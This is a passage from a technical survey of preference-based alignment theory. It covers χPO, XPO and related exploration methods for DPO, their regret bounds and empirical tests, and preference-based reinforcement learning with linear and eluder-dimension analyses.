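| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The best results of χPO and DPO are within noise of each other. χPO does better when β is very small or training continues for too long, which is when the theory predicts DPO will overoptimize. Part of the gap at equal β is expected, because χPO's penalty is stronger at the same β. A developer who can tune β and stop DPO early would gain little from χPO on this task.

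The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem. Density ratios for whole responses can be very large and sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced $z$ in the link with a clipped power of $z$. They chose the exponent and the weight of the log term by a small grid search, while DPO had no comparable extra parameters. Judging by the listed settings, five of the six χPO rows used the exponent ¼. Ignoring the clipping, that exponent allows density ratios up to $(1 + R_{\max}/\beta)^4$, or about 190,000 at $R_{\max} = 2$ and β = 0.1. This is still far below the KL limit, and Huang and colleagues say their proof extends to such links with a slower rate in $n$. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of a stronger penalty more than the specific link $z + \log z$.

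### Private and corrupted labels

χPO's theorem assumes honest labels, whereas real labels may contain deliberate errors or noise that the developer adds to protect the judges' privacy. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, handle both by replacing the log loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label. A wrong label on a pair that the model predicts with 99.9% confidence costs 6.9 under the log loss but only about 1 under the squared loss, so a few bad labels have less influence.

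For privacy, each label is flipped at random with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ before the learner receives it, where ε is now the privacy parameter and a smaller value means more privacy. The algorithm multiplies the labels, coded as ±1, by $c(\varepsilon) = (e^\varepsilon+1)/(e^\varepsilon-1)$, which makes them correct on average. For corruption, a fraction α of the labels can come from an arbitrary distribution. If the corruption happens before the random flipping, the error is at most of order

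$$e^{2R_{\max}}\,\frac{V_{\max}}{R_{\max}}\,\sqrt{C}\left(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\alpha}\right).$$

The coefficient $C$ still refers only to the comparator. At ε = 1, flipping changes 27% of the labels, and the bound requires 4.7 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. If an attacker corrupts the labels after flipping, the last term becomes $\sqrt{\alpha\, c(\varepsilon)}$, because the correction also magnifies the attacker's labels.

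More data cannot reduce the corruption term, and the factor in front of $\sqrt{\alpha}$ makes it large. With $R_{\max} = V_{\max} = 2$, perfect coverage and 1% corrupted labels, the term is 5.5 before multiplying by the unspecified constant, and 5.5 is more than the reward range. Zhou and colleagues believe a better analysis could replace $\sqrt{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$, which would lower this figure to 0.55.

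They also protect the prompts and responses by sampling the final policy at random, giving higher probability to policies with lower loss. When ε is small, the privacy factor in the error bound is then smaller, $1 + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ instead of $c(\varepsilon)$. However, nobody can sample this way efficiently from a large policy class, so Zhou and colleagues present the result as a benchmark for future algorithms.

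## Learning online with exploration

An offline method can at best compete with the policies that its data cover. An online learner can add missing responses to the data, but only if its policy generates them. Labelling samples from the current policy may not be enough, because the policy may almost never generate the good responses that need labels.

### How online DPO can get stuck

Online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration because it finds new responses only by chance. They prove that for every β below about 0.087, there is a problem on which, with probability of about one third or more, all of online DPO's policies stay at least 1/8 below the optimal regularized reward for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds.

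The problem has one prompt and two responses. The common response has reward ½. The rare one has reward 1, and the reference policy gives it with probability $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. The policy class contains only the reference policy and the regularized optimum, which almost always gives the rare response.

As long as both responses in every pair are the common one, the data contain no information. The DPO loss is then $\log 2$ per pair for both policies, so the algorithm may keep the reference policy. The proof breaks the tie this way, and gradient descent from the reference policy would also stay there because the gradient is zero. The chance that a round produces the rare response is at most 2ε, so the response typically takes on the order of $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds to appear.

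| β | Reference probability of the rare response | Rounds in the lower bound | Shortfall of the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 520 | 260 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 | 0.37 |

At β = 0.05 the obstacle is trivial, since a dozen samples will probably include the rare response. A smaller β makes rarer responses worth finding, though it doesn't make any given response harder to find, because always giving a response of probability ε incurs a KL penalty of $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The construction keeps this penalty at 1/8, so the response becomes exponentially rarer as β shrinks.

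The same example defeats offline DPO and iterative DPO, which draws large batches from a few successive policies.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie and colleagues change online DPO in two places. Their algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), starts with $\pi_1 = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and an empty dataset. In round $t$ it does the following:

1. Draw a prompt $x_t$, one response $a_t$ from the current policy $\pi_t$, and one response $b_t$ from the reference policy.
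2. Ask the judge which response is better, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
3. Compute the next policy,

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \Big\{ \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(b_i \mid x_i) + \mathcal{L}_t(\pi) \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the ordinary DPO loss on all $t$ comparisons and $\alpha > 0$ sets the strength of exploration. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest regularized reward.

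The added sum favours policies that give the reference responses low probability. In the two-response example, after one round with two common responses, the DPO loss is still tied. But at β = 0.01 the regularized optimum gives the common response a log-probability of −37.5, compared with almost zero under the reference policy. Any positive α breaks the tie, so in the second round XPO gives the rare response, which the judge almost certainly compares with the common one.

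Drawing the second response from the reference policy matters too. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small β, even if the reference policy has good coverage. For example, a nearly deterministic policy can produce the same response twice, in which case the learner gets no information. The second response can also come from any other fixed policy or from a mixture of past policies, although the coverability bound applies only when the source is fixed.

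### Why the extra term is optimistic

XPO's extra term is the supervised term that makes offline DPO pessimistic, with the opposite sign.

Every policy $\pi$ maximizes the regularized objective for its own implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + c(x)$. Labels do not determine the constant $c(x)$, so suppose we choose it to make the average implicit reward of reference responses equal their average true reward. The highest regularized reward attainable under this implicit reward is then

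$$V(\pi) = J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

We call this the policy's implied value. It depends on $\pi$ only through the average of $-\log\pi(b \mid x)$ over reference responses, so lowering the probability of those responses raises the implied value. XPO therefore searches for a policy that fits the labels well and whose implicit reward makes large improvements over the reference policy seem possible.

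The implied value is correct for the regularized optimum. In the example with responses A, B and C at β = 0.2, the reference policy earns 0.52 and the second term is 0.62. Their sum, 1.14, is the best regularized reward that any policy can achieve. A policy with a higher implied value must imply the wrong reward for some response. If the policy often gives responses whose implied rewards are too high, the judge compares them with reference responses, and the labels correct the error.

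For responses built from several actions, the argument uses the Bellman error, which measures whether the estimated value of an action agrees with its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Let $f(s,a)$ estimate the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and define

$$V_f(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{f(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi_f(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(f(s,a) - V_f(s))/\beta}.$$

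If action $a_h$ always leads from $s_h$ to $s_{h+1}$, the Bellman error at step $h$ is $f(s_h,a_h) - r(s_h,a_h) - V_f(s_{h+1})$. Summing the log ratios over a trajectory τ, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_f(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} = r(\tau) - V_f(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Bellman error}_h.$$

The optimal policy has no Bellman errors, which recovers the identity behind DPO. For other policies, the DPO loss penalizes differences between the summed Bellman errors of two trajectories for the same prompt. The optimism term raises the prompt's estimated value $V_f(s_1)$. Earlier algorithms had to solve difficult constrained optimization problems to combine these two goals, but here both terms are differentiable functions of log-probabilities.

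### The guarantee

The theorem assumes that

- judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and total rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$;
- the policy class contains the regularized optimum;
- every policy in the class keeps its implicit rewards within the bound $V_{\max}$;
- each action has a predictable effect, though prompts can be random and the learner need not know the effects in advance.

With a suitable α, XPO then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a universal constant,

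$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max} + R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

The bound has no explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and doesn't require the reference policy to cover good responses. A developer who cares about the true reward can therefore let β shrink as $T$ grows, as long as coverability stays moderate for the policy classes that a smaller β requires. For policies built from $d$ linear features, a more general version of the bound replaces coverability with a quantity of order $d$, and the error is of order $R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\,d/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

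The theorem sets

$$\alpha = \frac{c\,\beta}{(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T\,C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)}}$$

for an unspecified constant $c$. In the two-response example with β = 0.01, $R_{\max} = 1$, δ = 0.05, $c = 1$ and 1,000 rounds, α is about 0.00007. The optimism term then gives the rare response an advantage of 0.0027 per round, which is much less than the effect of one label. If the judge prefers the common response in the first informative comparison, which happens 38% of the time, XPO returns to the reference policy. The accumulated optimism outweighs that label after about 100 rounds, and XPO tries the rare response again. Online DPO would have to wait for it to appear by chance, which could take more than 100,000 rounds.

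If the two responses are equally good, the reference policy is optimal, but XPO still tests the rare response whenever the accumulated optimism exceeds the evidence against it. On average, it uses about 90 of the first 1,000 rounds on these tests, or about 1,000 rounds in a run of 100,000 with α reset for that length. The number of wasted rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, consistent with the theorem.

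The bound for XPO is much looser than these calculations. With its universal constant set to 1, it guarantees an error of 1/8 in the two-response problem only after about 100 million rounds. The lower bound for online DPO exceeds that number only when β is below about 0.0065. For larger β, the two theorems do not prove that XPO needs fewer rounds than online DPO on this problem, although the direct calculation at β = 0.01 strongly suggests that it does.

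### The proof

The proof starts by splitting the error of each policy. Let $e_\pi(a,b)$ be the error in the policy's implicit reward gap between responses $a$ and $b$, meaning the implicit gap minus the true one. Since $V(\pi^\star_\beta) = J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)$, adding and subtracting the implied value gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi) = \big[V(\pi^\star_\beta) - V(\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, a \sim \pi,\, b \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e_\pi(a,b)\big].$$

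The first bracket is positive only if the policy's implied value is too low, and the optimism term counteracts such underestimation. The second part is how much the policy overrates its own responses relative to reference responses. Xie and colleagues prove a more general version, in which any policy can replace the reference policy.

**Potential argument.** Training controls the squared errors on pairs from earlier rounds, but the second part concerns responses from the current policy. Let $e_t$ be the error function of $\pi_t$, and let $\varepsilon_t^2$ be the average of $e_t^2$ over the distributions that generated the earlier pairs. The proof shows that

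$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_t,\, b \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e_t(a,b)]\big)^2}{\max\{V_{\max}^2,\; (t-1)\,\varepsilon_t^2\}} \;\lesssim\; C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log T.$$

A term in this sum is large if the policy fits the past data well but is very inaccurate on its own new responses. The inequality limits how much this can happen over the whole run.

To prove this, let μ be the distribution that achieves the coverability coefficient. Each response counts as new until the total probability that earlier policies gave it reaches $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu(a)$. No policy gives a response more than $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu(a)$ probability in one round, so new responses account for a total probability of at most $2C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ over all rounds. For the other responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the error under the current policy in terms of the error on past data,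 as in the offline analysis. This bound depends on the ratio of a response's current probability to its total probability in earlier rounds. If a response has the same probability every round, these ratios are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their sum grows like $\log T$.

**Concentration.** Each policy minimizes XPO's objective, so its objective value is no higher than that of $\pi^\star_\beta$, which belongs to the class. The likelihood-ratio argument for reward estimation still works when past data determine which policy generates the next response. Write $L = 8(V_{\max}+R_{\max})e^{2R_{\max}}$ and $\ell = \log(|\Pi|T/\delta)$. Up to constants, for every round after the first,

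$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\big[V(\pi^\star_\beta) - V(\pi_t)\big] + \frac{\varepsilon_t^2}{L^2} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\ell}{t-1} + \frac{\alpha V_{\max}}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{t-1}}.$$

The factor $L$ converts errors in preference probabilities into errors in reward gaps. It is exponential in $R_{\max}$ but only linear in $V_{\max}$. The true gap always lies within the reward range, so an implicit gap far outside that range gives a clearly different preference probability from the true one.

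**Choosing α.** Combining the two inequalities and leaving out factors of $\log T$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi_t)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{\alpha L^2 C_{\mathrm{cov}}}{\beta} + \frac{\beta\,\ell}{\alpha T} + V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{T}}.$$

The first term grows with α and corresponds to rounds spent testing responses that turn out not to be better. The second shrinks with α and corresponds to good responses that the algorithm is slow to try. Up to constants, the theorem sets $\alpha = (\beta/L)\sqrt{\ell/(T C_{\mathrm{cov}})}$, which makes both terms equal to $L\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\ell/T}$. The returned policy is the best of these policies, so it satisfies the same bound.

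### From average error to cumulative regret

The proof bounds the average error of all the policies used, which is more than the theorem needs. Multiplying the average by $T$ gives the cumulative regret:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi_t)\big] \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\,T\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}\;\log T.$$

It grows like $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithms. The length of the run has to be fixed in advance because α depends on $T$.

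This regret counts only the responses from $\pi_t$, but in every round the judge also reads a response from the reference policy, which never improves. In the two-response example, the reference response almost always falls 0.5 short in true reward. Counting these responses would add about 500 to the regret over 1,000 rounds, and this amount grows in proportion to $T$.

This doesn't matter when the labels come from paid annotators. If a company collects labels by showing two answers to its users, however, half of the answers stay at the quality of the original model throughout training. Drawing the second answer from a mixture of past policies should make it better as those policies improve, but the $\sqrt{T}$ bound above doesn't cover that version.

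### Where the theorem is hard to apply

The theorem assumes that XPO minimizes its objective exactly in each round. For policies with linear features, the DPO loss is convex, but the log-probabilities in the optimism term are concave, so the full objective may not be convex. Xie and colleagues note that the problem becomes convex when β is large compared with the reward range, and expect it to get harder as β approaches zero, where exploration matters most.

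The bound $V_{\max}$ is also needed for the minimum to exist. If a reference response lost its comparison, lowering its probability reduces both the DPO loss and the optimism term, so the objective could go to minus infinity in a class with unbounded log ratios. Long texts rarely repeat, so this could apply to every reference response that lost. Practical training has to rely on a small α and a limited number of gradient steps to prevent this divergence.

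The optimism term also takes probability away from reference responses without determining which responses gain it. If the policy class is unrestricted, a policy could move that probability to any unseen text, including gibberish, and score equally well until a judge saw that text. The coverability coefficient in the bound is then as large as the number of possible responses. Efficient exploration therefore depends on how the model generalizes from the responses already judged.

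Outside text generation, it also matters that the theorem needs coverability of whole trajectories and doesn't apply when actions have random effects, because a log ratio then reflects chance as well as reward.

### VPO, SELM and COPO

Cen and colleagues' algorithm from 2024 is called Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO). As mentioned earlier, its guarantee covers only linear contextual bandits.

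Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, derive almost the same loss as XPO from a different starting point. Their method, SELM, looks for a reward function that fits the labels and makes the best achievable regularized reward high compared with the reference policy's. The paper's original version had no sample-complexity guarantee, but the revised version has a $\sqrt{T}$ regret bound. The proof follows XPO's, and Zhang and colleagues say the technique is not their contribution.

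The SELM bound is much weaker than the XPO bound when β is small. SELM's constant $R_{\max}$ bounds the log ratio itself, so this constant corresponds to $V_{\max}/\beta$ in the XPO theorem. SELM's stated regret therefore contains a factor of $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, and the terms in its proof give the square of this factor. The corresponding factor in the XPO theorem is $(V_{\max}+R_{\max})e^{2R_{\max}}$, which does not depend on β and is about 220 when XPO's $V_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ are both 2.

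The theorem also applies to a different algorithm from the one tested. Like XPO, the theoretical version compares one response from the latest policy with one from the reference policy. The pseudocode for this version replaces the reference policy after each round, but the proof treats it as fixed.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that SELM explores more selectively than DPO. They prove that SELM's extra term lowers the probability of responses from the policy that minimizes the expected implicit reward under a KL penalty. But their proof shows that this policy is always the reference policy, so the result only restates that the term makes reference responses less likely. It doesn't show that good unseen responses gain more probability than bad ones.

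Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, reward the policy for giving responses that are rare in the collected data. Their analysis assumes a reward linear in $d$ known features and adds a bonus proportional to the policy's uncertainty, measured with the same kind of covariance norm that pessimistic offline methods subtract. With one new comparison per round, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\kappa\, d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

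The link factor κ has the same understated exponent here as in Zhu and colleagues' lemma. The theorem's statement also doesn't specify which policies generate the two responses. This matters because comparing two identical responses cannot reduce uncertainty.

Bai and colleagues get a practical algorithm, COPO, by replacing the uncertainty bonus with $1/\sqrt{N(x,a)+\lambda}$, where $N$ counts how often the data contain response $a$ to prompt $x$. This would be the exact uncertainty of a single response if each response had its own parameter and the learner observed responses separately. But each comparison depends on the parameters of two responses, so the count is only a substitute. Exact counts would also be useless for long texts, so COPO estimates them with a small network. The network learns to predict random coin flips attached to the responses, and its predictions move towards zero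 for responses that appear often. The regret theorem doesn't directly cover the final objective, which combines this bonus with the DPO loss.

| Method | What the bonus favours | Setting of the theorem | Main factor besides $\sqrt{T}$ | Gap between theorem and tested algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Low probability for reference responses | General policy classes, predictable transitions | $(V_{\max}+R_{\max})e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}}$ | Three large batches instead of many rounds |
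| VPO | Similar to XPO, according to Xie and colleagues | Linear contextual bandits | Exponential dependence on the regularization parameter | Not compared here |
| SELM | Low probability for reference responses | General policy classes, whole responses as actions | $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$ as stated, its square in the proof | Different pairs, changing reference policy |
| COPO | Responses that are rare in the data | Rewards linear in known features | $\kappa d$ | DPO loss with estimated counts |

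XPO has the strongest theorem of the four for small β and general policy classes. COPO's bound has no explicit exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ either, but it assumes that the true reward is linear in known features.

### Tests on language models

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. They used an existing pipeline for iterative DPO with three rounds, a large batch of prompts in each, and a trained preference model as judge. The baseline was the same pipeline with α = 0. They also compared against a model from a version of the pipeline that generates eight responses per prompt, four times as many as the main pipeline, and compares the best with the worst.

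| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Best and worst of eight responses | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 both compare chat answers, while GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. XPO is ahead of iterative DPO by about two points on both chat tests, though it was slightly behind on both after the first round. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by three to four points between training runs with different random seeds, so this experiment doesn't establish an advantage. They also describe the pairs as coming from the current policy, whereas the theorem requires one response in each pair to come from a fixed policy.

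Zhang and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They tuned iterative DPO with a grid search, kept its best settings for SELM, and trained both methods for three rounds on UltraFeedback, using a small reward model to rank the responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.3% with SELM and 22.2% with iterative DPO, up from 8.0% before any preference training. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 34.7% with SELM and 33.2% with iterative DPO, up from 22.9%. Iterative DPO accounted for most of the improvement in both models.

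The result for Llama is especially hard to attribute to exploration. Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.0001 for Llama and 0.001 for Zephyr, and they report that the smaller value made SELM behave much like iterative DPO on Zephyr. They also selected α by the reward it produced on held-out prompts, so SELM had one more tuned parameter than the baseline.

Bai and colleagues later tested COPO on Zephyr and Llama 3 models and reported better results than several online baselines on chat and academic tests. None of these benchmarks isolates the case where the theory predicts a large advantage, in which a much better response exists but the reference policy almost never gives it. A more direct test would use tasks with verifiable answers that the starting model finds only once in thousands of attempts, and count how many labels each method needs to give those answers reliably.

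## Bounding regret when decisions extend over many steps

XPO's guarantee requires every action to have a predictable effect, but robots and patients respond partly at random. The usual model for such tasks is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP). At each of $H$ steps, the learner observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, earns a hidden reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a random next state. In each of $T$ episodes, the learner runs two policies and a judge compares their trajectories. Regret is usually the two policies' average shortfall from an optimal policy, summed over episodes.

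### One label for H steps

The label depends only on the difference between two total rewards, so the learner has to work out which steps earned them (the credit-assignment problem). Ordinary reinforcement learning solves this with Bellman updates, which estimate a state's value from the observed reward and the estimated value of the next state. Xu and colleagues point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) that these updates aren't available when the rewards are hidden and labels determine them only up to a shift.

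Linear rewards make the problem manageable. If $r(s,a) = \langle w^\star, \phi(s,a)\rangle$ for known $d$-dimensional features, a trajectory $\tau$ has total reward $\langle w^\star, \phi(\tau)\rangle$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of its step features. Each label comparing $\tau$ with $\tau'$ is a noisy measurement of $w^\star$ in the direction $\phi(\tau) - \phi(\tau')$. As long as the comparisons together cover all $d$ directions, none of them needs to isolate a single step.

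Learning the transitions is easier than learning the preferences, since each episode produces one label but $2H$ directly observed transitions. However, Shi and colleagues note in their analysis of imperfect label sources that biased labels change which policies the learner runs, and therefore which transitions it observes.

The size of reward gaps also matters when transitions are random. Suppose a safe policy always produces a middling outcome, while a risky one produces the best outcome 30% of the time and the worst otherwise. Judges prefer the best outcome to the middling one 82% of the time, and the middling one to the worst 62% of the time. With the sigmoid link, these gaps are 1.5 and 0.5, so the risky policy averages 0.6 above the worst outcome and the safe one 0.5. With a different link function, the same percentages could correspond to gaps of 1 and 0.5. The risky policy would then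 average only 0.45, and the safe one would be better. The learner therefore needs the correct link function, even though a ranking of outcomes would be enough if every action had a predictable effect.

### An optimistic algorithm for linear rewards

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, in *Dueling RL*, assume Bradley-Terry labels, a parameter $w^\star$ of length at most $W$ and trajectory features of length at most $B$. They first take the transitions as known, so the learner can compute the expected features $\phi(\pi)$ of any policy. Their algorithm, LPbRL, does the following in each episode $t$:

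1. Fit $\hat w_t$ to the labels so far by regularized maximum likelihood, and project it onto the set of parameters of length at most $W$.
2. Keep every policy $\pi$ that no other policy clearly beats, meaning that for all $\pi'$
$$\langle \hat w_t,\, \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\rangle + \gamma\,\|\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \ge 0.$$
3. Among these candidates, choose the pair $(\pi_t^1, \pi_t^2)$ with the largest $\|\phi(\pi_t^1) - \phi(\pi_t^2)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$.
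4. Run both policies, collect the label and add $x_t x_t^\top$ to $\bar V_t$, where $x_t = \phi(\pi_t^1) - \phi(\pi_t^2)$.

The matrix $\bar V_t$ starts as $\lambda_0$ times the identity and has the same role as $\Sigma$ in the offline bounds. The norm in step 3 is therefore large for pairs that the data cover poorly, and the algorithm picks the most informative comparison among policies that could still be optimal.

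In the earlier example of a robot that takes two steps, fast or slow, no amount of offline data could reveal which speed earns the reward. If the features are the numbers of fast and slow steps, LPbRL first compares two fast steps with two slow ones. Their true rewards differ by 2, so the first label favours the better speed with probability 88%.

**Confidence set.** The likelihood analysis shows that, with high probability, $\|w^\star - \hat w_t\|_{\bar V_t} \le \gamma$ in every episode. The radius $\gamma$ is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on $B$ and $W$.

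Because transitions are random, the judge sees two sampled trajectories whose feature difference $z_t$ varies around its expectation $x_t$. The average of $z_t z_t^\top$ is at least $x_t x_t^\top$ in every direction, because variance can only add to a mean square. A bound for the actual differences therefore also holds for the expected ones, apart from a correction that grows only logarithmically with $T$.

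**Regret of one episode.** If the confidence set contains $w^\star$, the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ passes the test in step 2. Each chosen policy $\pi_t^i$ also passes it, so its estimated shortfall against $\pi^\star$ is at most γ times the norm of their feature difference. The error in $\hat w_t$ adds at most the same amount again:

$$\langle w^\star,\, \phi(\pi^\star) - \phi(\pi_t^i)\rangle \;\le\; 2\gamma\,\|\phi(\pi^\star) - \phi(\pi_t^i)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \;\le\; 2\gamma\,\|x_t\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}.$$

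The last inequality holds because the algorithm could have chosen the pair $(\pi^\star, \pi_t^i)$ but chose one with a larger norm. Both policies therefore improve over time, unlike the fixed reference policy in XPO.

**Elliptical potential.** It remains to bound the sum of these norms. Each episode multiplies the determinant of $\bar V_t$ by $1 + \|x_t\|^2_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$. But the determinant cannot grow very fast, because after $T$ episodes it is at most $(\lambda_0 + 4B^2T/d)^d$. With $\lambda_0 = 4B^2$, every squared norm is at most 1, and $u \le 2\log(1+u)$ for $u$ between 0 and 1, so

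$$\sum_{t=1}^T \|x_t\|^2_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \le 2d\log(1 + T/d).$$

With ten features, the average norm is at most 0.12 over 10,000 episodes and 0.015 over a million. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the sum gives

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\gamma\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)},$$

which is of order $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms.

If an episode has ten steps with rewards of up to 1 each, κ is about 22,000. With ten features, and if constants are ignored, the regret bound then falls below the trivial limit of $10T$ only after about 480 million episodes. The paper's definition of κ, like the lemma of Zhu and colleagues, covers only half the possible range of reward differences.

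When the transitions are unknown, LPbRL estimates them from the observed steps. It gives each state and action a bonus that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits, and chooses the pair of policies with the largest combined uncertainty about reward and transitions. Estimating the transitions adds terms to the regret that grow with the numbers of states and actions.

The main obstacle to using LPbRL is step 2, which compares every policy with every other. A task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has about $10^{120}$ deterministic policies, even counting only those that depend only on the current state and step number. Pacchiano and colleagues also allow trajectory features that are not sums over steps, and with such features the best policy may depend on the whole history.

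### Eluder dimension

Analyses of nonlinear classes use the eluder dimension because there is no matrix whose determinant can measure progress. This dimension measures how often a learner can meet an input whose value the earlier inputs did not determine. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extended the idea from bandits to reinforcement learning.

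To define it for a function class $\mathcal{F}$, call an input $x$ α-independent of $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if two functions in the class nearly agree on the earlier inputs but differ at $x$:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f_1(x_i) - f_2(x_i)\big)^2} \le \alpha \quad\text{but}\quad f_1(x) - f_2(x) \ge \alpha.$$

The α-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\alpha' \ge \alpha$, every input is α'-independent of those before it. For linear functions of $d$ features, it is of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors.

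A small function class can have a large eluder dimension. For example, with a million possible inputs, a class could contain the function that is always 0 and, for each input, a function that equals 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The logarithm of the class size is only about 14, but the eluder dimension is a million, because observing 0 at some inputs doesn't reveal which other input, if any, has the value 1. The class size determines how well a fit generalizes to similar data, while the eluder dimension limits the regret from exploring new data.

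*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses this measure to extend the approach to general function classes. Its algorithm, PbOP, fits the preference probability of each trajectory pair directly by least squares, without a reward function. It measures uncertainty about a pair by the largest disagreement between any two preference functions that still fit the data. Like LPbRL, it discards policies that another policy clearly beats and runs the most uncertain pair of the remaining policies.

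If the eluder dimension is $d_E$ and the confidence set has squared radius $b$, this uncertainty can exceed α only about $d_E b/\alpha^2$ times. Summing over all levels of α bounds the total uncertainty by order $\sqrt{d_E b T}$, which replaces the elliptical potential. With $\mathcal{N}_P$ and $\mathcal{N}_F$ for the covering numbers of the transition and preference classes, and $d_P$ and $d_F$ for their eluder dimensions, the regret is of order

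$$\sqrt{d_P H T \log \mathcal{N}_P} + \sqrt{d_F T \log \mathcal{N}_F}.$$

For logistic preferences with $d$ features, the bound on the eluder dimension $d_F$ is of order $d\kappa^2$. The second term is then of order $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$, as in LPbRL, so the more general formula still depends on the link factor $\kappa$ through $d_F$.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $d_P\sqrt{T} + d_F\sqrt{T}$ for linear transition and preference models, where $d_P$ and $d_F$ are now the numbers of features. They start from a problem where each trajectory either succeeds or fails, and they turn each pair of outcomes into a preference label by preferring the success, or by flipping a coin when both trajectories have the same result. An algorithm that learned too quickly from preferences could therefore learn from success labels faster than the lower bound for those labels allows. Their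 upper bound for preferences exceeds their lower bound only by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ in the transition term and by logarithmic factors.

Their regret is based on preference probabilities instead of rewards, and the two can favour different policies when transitions are random. Suppose one policy always earns 1, and another earns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The second has twice the expected reward, but Bradley-Terry judges prefer the first policy's trajectory 58% of the time. Pacchiano and colleagues relate the two kinds of regret, but they define the preference between policies as the sigmoid of the difference in expected rewards. That definition gives the second policy a 73% chance of winning here, although judges would choose its trajectory only 42% of the time.

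### Running a reward-based algorithm on preferences

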